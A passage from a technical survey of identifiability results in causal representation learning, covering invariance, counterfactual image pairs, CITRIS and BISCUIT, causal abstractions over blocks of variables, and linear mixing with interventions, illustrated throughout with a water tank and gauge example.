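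Yao and colleagues tested the approach on numerical, image and multimodal data, and researchers have since run it on a physical device whose hidden variables are known. Under stronger assumptions, the observations need not be paired. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes a version for unpaired observations in which the set of visible variables differs between samples. If the mixing function is linear, the variables can be recovered up to their order.

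### Invariance without causation

The example with two cameras involved no intervention. The level was recoverable because it was the same in both views, whether because an engineer left it alone or because both cameras filmed the same tank. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) generalize this observation in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, where they show that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases of one theorem about what stays the same across a set of observations.

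Two conditions define the kind of invariance they need. Let $A$ be a group of latent variables.

1. Some property of the variables in $A$ is the same across the observations. For pairs and simultaneous views, the property is their exact value. For unpaired interventional data, it may be their distribution.
2. No function that also depends on variables outside $A$ has the same property in common across the observations.

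An encoder then recovers $A$ as a block if it preserves enough information about the observations and respects the invariance.

The tank example shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose the water's colour is a third latent variable, the gauge is reconnected, and the engineer pumps water in every pair. The colour stays the same within each pair, so it meets the first condition, but so does the gauge's error, $z_2-0.8z_1$. A learned coordinate equal to colour plus error would therefore pass every check, although it depends on both level and reading. Recovering the colour by itself requires pairs in which the gauge's error changes too. The theorem about content and style requires the changed variables to be able to take any nearby value for the same reason. Pumping moves level and reading together along a line, so anything that is constant along that line cannot be distinguished from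 content.

In a synthetic experiment, Yao and colleagues found that methods whose stated assumptions include interventions needed only an invariant distribution to recover the variables, even when the change that preserved it was not a valid intervention in any causal model. They also report better results in estimating treatment effects from images in a real ecology experiment, where the data did not meet the assumptions of earlier methods.

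The learner still requires information beyond the observations themselves. This includes which observations share an invariance and the size of the block $A$, which the definition takes as known. In the tank example, the information is that two frames belong together and that one variable is invariant across them. The invariance also doesn't determine the direction of causation between level and reading. Yao and colleagues therefore separate finding the variables, which requires an invariance, from finding the arrows between them, which usually requires interventions or explicit assumptions about the graph.

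## Pairs taken before and after an intervention on one variable

When the gauge works, a learner that looks for coordinates that change one at a time returns the gauge's error instead of its reading. Brehmer and colleagues proved that pairs can identify the level, the reading and the causal arrow between them, provided that each intervention sets a single variable independently of its usual causes.

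### The pairs and the assumptions

In each counterfactual pair, the intervention targets one variable or none, and all other variables keep their noise and equations. The solution function $s$ maps the noise to the latent variables, $z=s(\varepsilon)$, by solving the causal equations in order.

The theorem assumes the following:

- The learner knows the number of variables, and every variable and noise term can take any real value.
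- The noise terms have a continuous density that is positive everywhere.
- The causal graph has no cycles and is faithful, meaning that no two effects cancel so exactly that they hide a dependence.
- For any fixed values of its causes, each variable is a smooth, invertible function of its own noise, with a smooth inverse. The mixing function is also smooth and invertible on the set of images it produces.
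- Interventions are perfect and random, and each one targets at most one variable. Every variable is the target in some pairs, and some pairs have no intervention.

The learner doesn't know the graph, the intervention targets, or how often each target occurs. Under these assumptions, two models produce the same distribution of pairs if and only if they agree up to the order of the variables and an invertible rescaling of each one. Brehmer and colleagues illustrate these permitted differences with a row of dominoes. One model may number the dominoes from the front and record whether each is standing, while another may number them from the back and record whether each has fallen.

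### An example with numbers

Take a gauge that shows twice the level plus an error:

$$z_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_2=2z_1+\varepsilon_2 .$$

With noise $(1,\,0.5)$, the level is 1 and the reading is 2.5. If the engineer pumps the level down to $-1$, the error stays at 0.5 and the reading falls to $-2+0.5=-1.5$. If she instead unhooks the gauge and turns the needle to 0, the level stays at 1.

Each frame corresponds to the noise values that the ordinary equations would have needed to produce it. Brehmer and colleagues call these values noise encodings and write them as $e=s^{-1}(z)$. Here $e_1=z_1$ and $e_2=z_2-2z_1$. For example, when the level is 1, a working gauge would need an error of $-2$ to show 0.

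| Frame | $z_1$ (level) | $z_2$ (reading) | $e_1$ | $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Level set to $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1.5$ | $-1$ | 0.5 |
| Reading set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $-2$ |

Pumping changes both causal variables, but each intervention changes exactly one noise encoding. Brehmer and colleagues prove this for the general case in their supplement. Any variable outside the target still follows its old equation with its old noise, so its noise encoding stays the same. A rule that favours coordinates that change one at a time would therefore select the noise encodings over the causal variables.

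Perfect interventions provide evidence against this choice. If the level had been $-1$ when the engineer turned the needle to 0, the new reading would still be 0, but its encoding would be $0-2(-1)=2$ instead of $-2$. If she draws new readings from a standard Gaussian without looking at the water, the readings are independent of the level, but at level $z_1$ their encodings have mean $-2z_1$. In a rival model with $e_1$ and $e_2$ as its causal variables, she would therefore be choosing a value that depends on the level. The value set by a perfect intervention cannot depend on the level, so the theorem excludes the rival model.

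### How the proof works

Suppose a second model with mixing function $g'$ produces the same distribution of pairs. Each frame then has true variables $z$ and second-model variables $z'$, and $\varphi=g'^{-1}\circ g$ maps $z$ to $z'$. The proof shows that $\varphi$ can only reorder and rescale the variables.

The argument begins by matching the targets. In the tank, a pair is a point with four coordinates, $(z_1,z_2,\tilde z_1,\tilde z_2)$. Turning the needle produces only points with $\tilde z_1=z_1$, and pumping produces only points with $\tilde z_2-2\tilde z_1=z_2-2z_1$. Each equation describes a three-dimensional surface. The two surfaces meet only where neither variable changes, and an intervention produces such a point with probability zero. With $n$ variables, each target has its own surface of dimension $n+1$, with $n$ dimensions for the starting state and one for the new value. Applying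 $\varphi$ to both frames must map the true model's surfaces onto the rival's, which matches each target in one model with a target in the other, so the learner doesn't need target labels. The model built from noise encodings also meets this condition, because its surfaces match those of the true model.

The next step relies on interventions being perfect in both models. When the intervention targets the reading, the new reading is independent of the old state, and so is the new value of the matching rival variable. But that rival value is also some function of the new reading and the old state. For every old state, this function must therefore turn the same distribution of new readings into the same distribution of rival values.

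The function must preserve the distribution for every old state, and on the real line this prevents it from varying with the old state. We rescale the readings and the rival values so that each is uniform between 0 and 1. A smooth map of this interval to itself that preserves the uniform distribution cannot have zero slope anywhere, because it would then squeeze a short interval into a much shorter one, which would receive too much probability. The map therefore rises throughout or falls throughout, and the only such maps that preserve the distribution are the identity $u\mapsto u$ and the reflection $u\mapsto 1-u$. The function cannot jump from one to the other as the old state varies smoothly, so it is the same for every old state.

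Since any new reading can occur with any level, the rival variable is a function of the reading alone. The same argument applies to every other target. The false component in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* is a function of two variables and yet independent of the first, but it does not contradict the lemma. Its construction compensates for the way the second variable's distribution depends on the first, and there is no such dependence under a perfect intervention, because the value it sets has the same distribution in every state.

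The graph then follows from which variables respond to which interventions. Pumping the level from 1 to $-1$ moves the reading from 2.5 to $-1.5$, but turning the needle leaves the level at 1. Reordering and rescaling the variables preserves these responses, so the two models agree on which variables are upstream of which. To find the direct causes, one proves that the noise terms also match one to one, then checks which upstream variables each equation depends on. The pairs therefore determine the direction of causation, which single frames of the Gaussian tank did not. This also helps with naming the variables, since an analyst who knows that water levels drive gauges can identify the level as the variable that changes the other when intervened on.

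### When an assumption fails

Brehmer and colleagues consider perfect interventions the least realistic assumption, and they show by example that the theorem fails without it. If the engineer only jolts the gauge and never unhooks it, the gauge draws a fresh error but still follows the level. For any number $c$, a rival model can then replace the reading $z_2$ with $u=z_2+cz_1$, which equals $(2+c)z_1+\varepsilon_2$. A jolt still redraws only $\varepsilon_2$, and all these models produce the same pairs. With $c=-2$, the rival variable is the gauge's error and the model has no arrow from the level to it, so the pairs don't determine whether the level affects the reading.

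The restriction to real values is just as important. In another of their counterexamples, both variables are angles, like the positions of pointers on two round dials. The second pointer follows the first with some error, and an intervention spins it to a uniformly random angle. A rival model has the second pointer's angle relative to the first as its second variable, and no arrow between its variables. After a spin, this relative angle is also uniform wherever the first pointer stands, so the intervention looks perfect in the rival model too. The lemma fails because every rotation preserves the uniform distribution on a circle, and the amount of rotation can vary smoothly with the cause. Variables with several dimensions have the same problem, so the theorem doesn't cover an object's whole position as a single variable that an intervention resets at once.

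Missing interventions are less of a problem. The supplement cites a result by von Kügelgen and colleagues that intervening on the gauge can be enough to recover the level. Brehmer and colleagues leave open how a given set of missing interventions affects the other variables.

The theorem also requires every causal variable to be visible in the image. If the room's temperature affected both the water and the gauge's spring but left no visible trace, it would be a hidden common cause, which the team describes as an unsolved problem for the field. Noise in the image may be easier to handle. The theorem assumes a deterministic mixing function, but the team's software allows for noise, and they think the proof could be extended to cover it.

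### A model without an explicit graph

The direct way to apply the theorem is to train a variational autoencoder whose latent variables follow a learnable causal graph. Brehmer and colleagues tried this on six image data sets with three causal variables each. Learning the graph and the variables together did not work reliably, so they trained a separate model for each possible graph and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Even then, the median disentanglement score over three runs was at least 0.98 on four data sets but only 0.45 and 0.43 on the other two. The failed models often had the right connections with some arrows reversed. A graph with a reversed arrow can fit individual images as well as the correct graph does, and correcting the arrow gradually would worsen the fit before improving it.

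Their alternative, the implicit latent causal model, encodes each image as noise encodings and handles a pair as follows:

1. An encoder network maps each image to a Gaussian distribution over its noise encodings.
2. An intervention encoder compares the two images and assigns a probability to each possible target, including none. A variable gets a higher probability the more its encoding has changed.
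3. For every variable outside the target, the model replaces the two encodings with one shared value, a randomly weighted average of the two.
4. A decoder network reconstructs both images. If the model has chosen the wrong target or blended the coordinates, the shared values lose information and the reconstruction gets worse.
5. For the target, a learned solution function computes the causal variable, $\tilde z_i=s_i(\tilde e_i;e_{\setminus i})$, from its new encoding and the encodings of the other variables.

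The training objective includes the density

$$p(\tilde e_i\mid e)=\tilde p(\tilde z_i)\left|\frac{\partial\tilde z_i}{\partial\tilde e_i}\right|,$$

where $\tilde p$ is a standard Gaussian. It rewards solution functions that make the new causal variable a standard Gaussian whatever the other encodings are. In the example, the encodings $-2$ and $2$ arose at levels 1 and $-1$, and the function $s_2=\tilde e_2+2e_1$ maps both to the reading 0. A function that ignored $e_1$ would leave the new values dependent on the level and receive a worse score. The dependence of $s_2$ on $e_1$ is the arrow from level to reading, so the network can represent the arrow without storing a graph.

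The team trained the model in four phases. The model first learned to reconstruct images, then to find encodings and targets, and then to use solution functions. In the last phase, the software estimated a causal order and restricted each solution function to variables earlier in that order. Introducing the solution functions late made a substantial difference because they disrupted the encoder when randomly initialized. An extra term in the objective encouraged the model to use all the targets, since it could otherwise collapse onto fewer dimensions.

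After training, an analyst can recover the graph by giving the learned variables and inferred targets to ENCO, an existing program for causal discovery. Alternatively, the analyst can use a heuristic that replaces one encoding at a time with an uninformative value and checks which solution functions change their output.

### Results and limits of the 2022 experiments

Brehmer and colleagues compared the model with three baselines. The first, a disentanglement autoencoder, uses pairs but assumes independent factors, much like the method of Locatello and colleagues. The second is a standard autoencoder trained on single images, and the third is slot attention, which divides an image into objects. The disentanglement score in the table reaches 1 when each learned variable helps predict only one true variable.

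| Data | Implicit causal model | Pairs, independent factors | Single images | Slot attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, nonlinear mixing | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Rendered objects, average over six graphs | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| CausalCircuit | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The rendered objects come from an adaptation of Causal3DIdent with three causal variables: the object's hue, the spotlight's hue and the spotlight's position. CausalCircuit shows a simulated robot arm that can press the buttons of three lights. The arm affects all three lights, and the green and blue lights also affect the red one.

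ENCO's graphs for the implicit model had no errors on any of the eight data sets. The heuristic made one error, on one of the six sets of rendered objects. For the baseline with independent factors, ENCO's graphs had 1 error on the two-variable data, an average of 1.67 on the rendered objects and 5 on CausalCircuit. These equal the numbers of arrows in the true graphs, as would happen if ENCO had found no arrows. Yet this baseline inferred the targets as accurately as the causal model, getting 96 to 100 per cent right. A learner that returns noise encodings would show both results, because the encodings reveal the target but are independent of each other, so there are no arrows between them. Inferring the targets accurately is therefore poor evidence that a model represents the variables correctly.

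To test larger systems, the team used linear causal equations and replaced the image with a simple rotation of the variables. The model reliably separated up to about 10 variables. With 15 or 20, it recovered both the variables and the graphs less accurately, even though a rotation is much easier to undo than a rendered scene.

The model also worked less well when the lights in CausalCircuit could only be on or off, which violates the assumption that latent variables are real-valued. A variable for whether a diamond is in the vault would violate it too, although later theorems cover some discrete latent variables. In 2022, Brehmer and colleagues called the setting "currently far from practical". They had tested only simplified data with few variables, and it remained unclear whether real video provides pairs whose noise is close enough to identical.

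### Video with a record of what was done

Two related methods use consecutive video frames and let the noise change between frames, but they require a record of the interventions. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the record lists the variables intervened on at each step. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) needs only a record of the action, such as where a robot arm moved, and infers which variables it affected.

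| | Before-and-after pairs | CITRIS | BISCUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of untouched variables | Stays the same | Fresh in every frame | Fresh in every frame |
| What the learner knows | At most one variable was the target | Every target | The action, but not its targets |
| Permitted interventions | Perfect, on single variables | Perfect or soft, on one or more variables | A switch between two mechanisms, on one or more variables |
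| Effects between variables | Within a frame | From one frame to the next | From one frame to the next |
| A variable that nobody moves | No general guarantee | Goes into a leftover group | Outside the theorem |

For the tank, fresh noise means the friction in the gauge may vary between frames. But the needle must respond to the level in the previous frame, not the current one. If the camera is too slow to catch the delay, the level appears to affect the reading instantly. As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, CITRIS then fails to find the graph. Its successor, iCITRIS, allows instant effects but requires perfect interventions.

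#### When part of a variable never moves

CITRIS learns which latent coordinates belong to which causal variable. It predicts each group of coordinates from the whole previous frame and from a single entry $I_i$ of the intervention record:

$$p(z^{t+1}\mid z^t,I^{t+1})=\prod_{i=0}^{K}p\big(z^{t+1}_{\psi_i}\mid z^t,I_i^{t+1}\big).$$

The group for variable $i$ is $\psi_i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if someone intervened on that variable. Group 0 has no intervention and contains everything else. If a coordinate mixed level and reading, its distribution would respond to both the pump and the tampering, but each group is allowed to depend on only one entry in the record.

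This requires the entries to vary separately. As with paired images, variables that always change together can be impossible to separate. Lippe and colleagues show that the same is true of two variables that never receive an intervention.

An intervention may also change only part of a variable. Suppose a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes, and each intervention transfers it to the other box without changing its position inside the box. One could describe the ball's location by a single coordinate, or by the box number and the position inside the box. The interventions affect only the box number, so they give no reason to treat the ball's position inside the box as part of the same variable.

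To handle such cases, Lippe and colleagues split each causal variable into a part that responds to the intervention and a part that doesn't. The unresponsive part must be independent of the intervention given the previous frame, and the two parts must be independent of each other given both the previous frame and the intervention. Among the splits that meet these conditions, they choose the one that puts the most information into the unresponsive part. The part that responds to the intervention is then the minimal causal variable.

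The theorem applies to models that, among those that fit the video best, put the most information into the leftover group. Such a model recovers each minimal causal variable in its own group if it has enough latent dimensions and no other entry in the record fully accounts for the intervention's effect. In the box example, it recovers the box number in its own group and puts the position inside the box in the leftover group.

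If an engineer tampers only with the gauge, the reading gets its own group, and the water level is grouped with the variables that nobody has intervened on. The level is then separate from the reading but may be blended with others in its group, such as the water's temperature.

The experiments included such an untouched variable in a version of the video game Pong. The team intervened on the ball and paddles but not on the score, and CITRIS correctly placed the score in the leftover group. They also tested CITRIS on videos of rendered objects with seven causal variables, some of them with several dimensions. They evaluated the models on frames in which the true variables were independent, to avoid mistaking correlation for blending. With seven object shapes, the better version of CITRIS explained an average of 98 per cent of the variance in each variable, and each group's strongest overlap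 with any variable other than its own averaged 4 per cent. An earlier method that also used the intervention record scored 80 per cent on the first measure and 29 per cent on the second.

The better version first trains an ordinary autoencoder and then learns an invertible map from its representation to the causal variables. The autoencoder needs no intervention data, so the map can be tested on objects missing from its own training data. When the team left out two shapes, the map still explained 94 per cent of the variance for those shapes, although overlap rose to 15 per cent. But these videos were all synthetic. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) later found that CITRIS failed to recover the known factors of a physical device, and the researchers could not determine why.

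#### Unknown targets with two mechanisms each

BISCUIT assumes that every variable has exactly two mechanisms, for example one for when a robot touches an object and one for when it doesn't. An unknown function of the action and the previous state determines which one applies. To see why this helps, suppose pumping raises the mean level by 1 and a jolt raises the mean reading by 1. An action can cause pumping, a jolt, both or neither.

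| Action | Level | Reading | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | $-0.71$ |
| Jolt | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The level and the reading each have two possible means, but the rotated coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have three, so a model restricted to two mechanisms per variable cannot use them, even though the noise is Gaussian.

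With more variables, the theorem requires two further conditions. The variables must have distinct interaction patterns, so that knowing whether an action affects one variable never fully determines whether it affects another. The effects must also vary enough. They can do so if the intervention changes the shape of a variable's distribution, such as its spread, and not just its mean. They can also do so if the effect depends on the previous state differently for each variable, as when a robot arm deflects several objects moving at different speeds. Only the second way covers Gaussian noise of constant size.

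The number of different actions can be small. With $m$ actions, each variable has a list of $m$ zeros and ones that shows which actions affect it. A list can't be all zeros or all ones, and no two variables can have identical or opposite lists. This allows up to $2^{m-1}-1$ variables, so four actions are enough for seven. Lippe and colleagues give an equivalent formula, $\lfloor\log_2K\rfloor+2$ actions for $K$ variables, when an action's targets don't depend on the previous state. In simulations, BISCUIT recovered six variables with four sets of interactions and nine variables with five.

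In 2023 the team also tested BISCUIT in a simulated kitchen with 18 causal variables, where an agent could open the microwave, turn on the stove or pick up an egg. BISCUIT received the images and the pixel at which each action took place. It explained 96 per cent of the variance on average, with an overlap of 15 per cent, while the best earlier method explained 63 per cent, with an overlap of 45 per cent. On a simulated robot hand with a cube, BISCUIT explained 97 per cent and the earlier methods at most 32 per cent. The robot comparison is less informative because the earlier methods failed to reconstruct the hand and the cube, and the team acknowledged that more tuning might have helped.

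The egg and the plate remained entangled in the kitchen. Lippe and colleagues attribute this to a strong built-in correlation, since the two objects can't occupy the same place and the agent can pick up only one at a time. The cube's position, rotation and velocity always changed through the same contacts, so the team scored them as a single block. BISCUIT has no counterpart to the theorem about minimal causal variables and leaves partial recovery to future work. If the recorded actions affect only the gauge, BISCUIT's own theorem gives no guarantee for the level.

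## Pairs in which several variables change together

The theorem of Brehmer and colleagues requires, for each variable, pairs in which an intervention sets that variable alone. Real interventions often can't do this. An engineer who opens the gauge may always disturb the thermometer beside it, and the valve may be out of reach. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on abstractions, keep the pairs but allow each intervention to set any group of variables. Some variables may never be targets, and the learner need not know how many variables there are. Under these weaker assumptions, the guarantee covers blocks of variables and the arrows between blocks, but only sometimes a single variable.

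### Merging variables into blocks

Here, a causal abstraction is a coarser causal model obtained by merging variables. Suppose a valve controls the water level and the level drives the gauge reading, so the graph is valve → level → reading. Merging level and reading gives a model with two blocks, valve → {level, reading}. In the merged graph, called the quotient graph, one block has an arrow to another if at least one variable in the first has an arrow to a variable in the second.

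Some mergers produce an invalid graph. If we merge the valve with the reading instead, the graph has a cycle, because one arrow runs from the block {valve, reading} to the level and another runs back.

Li and colleagues write $\theta\preceq\theta'$ if $\theta$ is an abstraction of $\theta'$. The true model $\theta^\star$ is identifiable up to the abstraction $\theta$ if, for every candidate $\theta'$,

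$$p_{\theta'}(x,\tilde x)=p_{\theta^\star}(x,\tilde x)\;\Longrightarrow\;\theta\preceq\theta'.$$

Models that fit the pairs may therefore disagree about what happens inside a block, but they all reduce to the same coarse model.

### The graphical criterion

Let $\mathcal I^\star$ be the family of intervention targets, meaning the groups of variables that interventions set with non-zero probability. For a target $S$, the non-descendant set $\mathrm{nd}(S)$ contains every variable that is neither in $S$ nor downstream of any member of $S$. These variables keep their values across the pair. Let $\mathbf{nd}(\mathcal I^\star)$ be the collection of sets $\mathrm{nd}(S)$ for all $S \in \mathcal I^\star$.

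The main theorem states that the pairs identify the model up to an abstraction with the graph

$$\mathcal G=\mathcal G^\star/\mathcal P\big(\sigma(\mathbf{nd}(\mathcal I^\star))\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ adds to the non-descendant sets every set that can be built from them by complements, intersections and unions. $\mathcal P$ then selects the smallest non-empty sets in this larger collection, which are the blocks. More simply, two variables belong to the same block if every intervention changes both or neither, whether directly or through arrows.

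A block therefore does not have to be a target itself. A few targets can separate many variables, since three targets allow up to eight patterns of "changes" and "stays the same". *Beyond identifiability* (2026) similarly notes that when interventions act on several variables at once, the number of environments needed by methods that compare whole environments can in principle grow more slowly than the number of variables.

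The proof sorts the pairs by which variables stay the same and matches each non-descendant set $N$ with a set of unchanged variables in the rival model. Intersections of these sets then separate the variables further, as in Locatello and colleagues' theorem for independent factors. The proof recovers the complement of $N$ from pairs in which every variable outside $N$ keeps its value.

The coarse graph has no cycles. No arrow can enter a non-descendant set from outside, because the variable it reached would then be a descendant. For any two blocks, some non-descendant set contains one but not the other, so a cycle through both would have to include an arrow entering that set from outside.

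### An example with three targets

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with five variables and the targets {3}, {3,4} and {4,5}. The non-descendant sets are {1,2,5} for the first two targets and {1,2} for the third, so the graph contains the chain 5 → 3 → 4. In the tank, 5 could be the valve, 3 the level and 4 the gauge reading, while 1 and 2 could be the lamp's brightness and the room's temperature, which nobody changes.

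| Variable | Target {3} | Target {3,4} | Target {4,5} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, brightness | stays | stays | stays |
| 2, temperature | stays | stays | stays |
| 3, level | changes | changes | changes |
| 4, reading | changes | changes | changes |
| 5, valve | stays | stays | changes |

The level is not a target in the last column, but it changes there because the valve controls it. The rows show three different patterns, so the blocks are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5}. The valve gets its own block, even though no intervention sets it alone, because it is the only variable in {1,2,5} that is not in {1,2}.

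The arrow {5} → {3,4} remains. Any arrows from brightness or temperature to the other variables become arrows from the block {1,2}, and no arrow can lead into that block. The arrow from level to reading is lost because both variables are in {3,4}.

A second theorem recovers one more variable. Take all targets with the same non-descendant set $N$ and find the variables they have in common:

$$\pi(N)=\bigcap\{S\in\mathcal I^\star:\mathrm{nd}(S)=N\}.$$

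If $\pi(N)$ contains a single real-valued variable, the pairs identify that variable up to an invertible rescaling. In the example, $\pi(\{1,2,5\})=\{3\}\cap\{3,4\}=\{3\}$, so the learner recovers the level separately. The unchanged variables are the same whether a pair came from {3} or {3,4}, but in both cases the new level is independent of the old state. This means that the argument Brehmer and colleagues used for single targets, about distribution-preserving maps of the real line, still applies. The other intersection, $\pi(\{1,2\})=\{4,5\}$, has two members, so the theorem does not cover it.

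The second theorem recovers the variable but not its arrows. Neither theorem guarantees that the learner recovers the reading separately from the level, though it may still be able to. Suppose a rival model replaces the reading $z_4$ with $z_4+cz_3$, where $z_3$ is the level. In pairs with target {4,5}, the engineer sets the reading, but the level still contains its old noise, so $z_4+cz_3$ does too unless $c=0$. This rules out the rival for any other $c$, because a perfect intervention must remove all influence of the old state on the variables it targets.

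### Two variables that always move together

Suppose a thermometer that measures the room's temperature hangs beside the gauge, and the engineer always resets both dials at once. Let

$$z_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_2=2z_1+\varepsilon_2,\qquad z_3=\varepsilon_3$$

be the level, the gauge and the thermometer, with independent standard Gaussian noise. A reset gives both dials fresh, independent standard Gaussian values. If all the pairs come from resets, every pair changes both dials, so the criterion puts them in one block.

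No method can separate them from these data. Define

$$p=\frac{z_2-z_3}{\sqrt2},\qquad q=\frac{z_2+z_3}{\sqrt2}.$$

Substituting the equations gives $p=\sqrt2\,z_1+\eta_p$ and $q=\sqrt2\,z_1+\eta_q$, where $\eta_p$ and $\eta_q$ are independent standard Gaussians. A reset also gives $p$ and $q$ fresh, independent standard Gaussian values. A model with the variables $z_1$, $p$ and $q$ therefore produces exactly the same pairs as the true model. In this model the level affects both $p$ and $q$, whereas in the true model it affects only the gauge. Both models have an arrow from the level to the block as a whole.

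The learned block can even depend on the level. In an appendix, Li and colleagues observe that a two-dimensional standard Gaussian keeps its distribution under any rotation, which is why their second theorem requires a single real-valued variable. Suppose a rival model rotates the values of the two dials by an angle that depends on the level. After a reset, the rotated values are still independent standard Gaussians at every level, so this model fits the pairs equally well, even though its variables for the dials depend on the level.

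This exposes a weakness in how the main theorem treats complements. The proof needs pairs in which everything outside $N$ stays the same, but here both dials change in every pair. Li and colleagues count two blocks as matching when their distributions are equal, which is weaker than requiring the learned block to be a function of the true one. For simultaneous views of one situation, Yao and colleagues prove that intersections of recovered blocks are always recoverable, but they prove this for complements only under an independence condition. The problem does not affect the water level, the unchanged variable here.

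#### A case that the criterion gets wrong

Now suppose that in some pairs the engineer pumps water instead of resetting the dials. Pumping changes the gauge but not the thermometer, so the criterion puts the dials in separate blocks. Yet the model with $p$ and $q$ still fits. Start with a level of 1, a gauge reading of 2.5 and a thermometer reading of 0.5, and pump the level down to $-1$:

| | Level | Gauge | Thermometer | $p$ | $q$ |
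|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| After | $-1$ | $-1.5$ | 0.5 | $-1.41$ | $-0.71$ |

Both $p$ and $q$ fall by 2.83, which is exactly the effect of the level in the rival model's equations with the noise held fixed. Both models satisfy every assumption that Li and colleagues list, but the rival model does not separate the gauge from the thermometer, so the theorem needs a further condition.

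The gap in the proof is in the step that matches unchanged variables between models. When the engineer pumps, the thermometer reading stays the same in the true model. In the rival model, $p$ and $q$ both change and only their difference stays the same, but the proof considers only individual variables. The invariance principle of Yao, Rancati and colleagues includes a condition to exclude this kind of blend.

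The counterexample relies on Gaussian noise of equal size and on dials that are always reset together. Non-Gaussian noise would generally rule out the rotation, and so would adding some pairs in which the engineer resets only one dial. The same rotation does not work in the five-variable example, because no two of variables 3, 4 and 5 belong to exactly the same targets.

### Assumptions and practical limits

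Most of the assumptions carry over from the single-variable theorem: perfect interventions, a smooth and invertible mixing function, continuous distributions, a faithful graph and true counterfactual pairs. When an intervention sets several variables, their new values must be independent of the old state but may depend on each other.

Li and colleagues suggest getting such pairs from distorted copies of images, successive observations of a changing system, or activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a neural network into another. These sources differ in how well they meet the assumptions. Successive observations usually come with fresh noise, whereas someone who patches a network can keep its other inputs fixed.

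Li and colleagues leave largely open how to learn such a model. Their only experiment uses linear equations, Gaussian noise and a rotation as the mixing function. Among solutions with sufficiently high likelihood, the learned encoder undid the rotation up to the predicted blocks. They describe the experiment as a toy problem and do not claim that the method scales.

### Later work on blocks

Suppose a learner has recovered the two dials as a block. Another model trained on the same data may use different coordinates inside that block, so editing the first coordinate may have a different effect in each model. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from known blocks and a known abstraction, and ask which changes of coordinates preserve the abstraction. They prove that a change preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only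 if it consists of an invertible transformation within each block, followed by a reordering of coordinates. The assignment of blocks to concepts must be updated to match the reordering.

Zaghw and colleagues give an example of a harmful change of coordinates with two binary variables, each forming its own block. The new first coordinate is 1 if the two variables differ and 0 if they agree. Setting the original first variable to 0 then copies the second coordinate into the first, so the intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value. They conclude that interventions should set whole blocks, since the coordinates inside a block are not identifiable.

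They tested the idea on synthetic data with two blocks of two variables. They chose an edit in one autoencoder, translated it into the coordinates of four others and compared the decoded results with the correct ones. The normalised squared error was at most 0.012 in those four, compared with about 0.007 in the original. They excluded six further models that had not reconstructed the data accurately enough. They used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts, and the architecture matched the process that generated the data. They describe recovering the blocks and the abstraction from data as still an open problem.

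Other work from 2026 relaxes different assumptions. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, assume that each hidden factor has "anchors", variables connected to that factor and no other. This assumption makes the graph between the factors identifiable, but not their values. *Jigsaw-CRL* (2026) shows that when some latent variables are missing, soft interventions can still identify blocks and their causal order, provided every remaining variable is a target.

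Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, include counterfactual observations among the strong assumptions that real systems may not satisfy. They use unpaired data and allow soft interventions on unknown groups of variables. They aim to recover all the variables that are ever targeted as a single block. The interventions must be varied enough, and every direct cause of a variable in the block must also be in the block. Tampering only with a working gauge violates the second condition, because the water level affects the reading but is never targeted.

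## Interventions without matched pairs

Without matched pairs, a learner can only compare the distributions of observations from different experimental conditions. These comparisons can still be enough to recover the latent variables, but theorems that assume less about the mixing function and the causal equations generally require more interventions.

### Linear mixing and one perfect intervention per variable

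In 2023, Squires and colleagues proved identifiability in the linear case, where each measurement is a weighted sum of latent variables that follow linear equations with Gaussian noise. The learner has observational data and data from one perfect intervention on each latent variable, but doesn't know which variable each intervention targets. These data identify the causal graph, and the latent variables up to order and scale. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues explain in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* that this proof relies on precision matrices, the inverses of covariance matrices.

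Solving each variable's equation for its noise, scaled to variance 1, gives $\varepsilon=Bz$, where the matrix $B$ has one row per variable. The precision matrix of the latent variables is then $\Theta=B^\top B$. An intervention on one variable replaces that variable's row $r$ with a new row $\tilde r$ and leaves the other rows alone, so

$$\Delta\Theta=\tilde r^\top\tilde r-r^\top r .$$

This matrix has rank at most 2. A root variable (one without causes) has a single non-zero entry in its row both before and after the intervention, so the change has rank 1.

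Take the gauge with $z_1=\varepsilon_1$ and $z_2=2z_1+\varepsilon_2$. In one folder the engineer pumps the level to random Gaussian values with standard deviation ½. In another she unhooks the gauge and draws readings from a standard Gaussian. Then

$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Theta_{\text{pump}}-\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Theta_{\text{unhook}}-\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}-4&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

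The first change has rank 1. The second has determinant $-4$, so its rank is 2.

Invertible linear mixing preserves these ranks, so the learner can read them off the measurements. Suppose two sensors record $x_1=z_1+z_2$ and $x_2=z_2$. Pumping then changes the sensors' precision matrix by

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\-3&3\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

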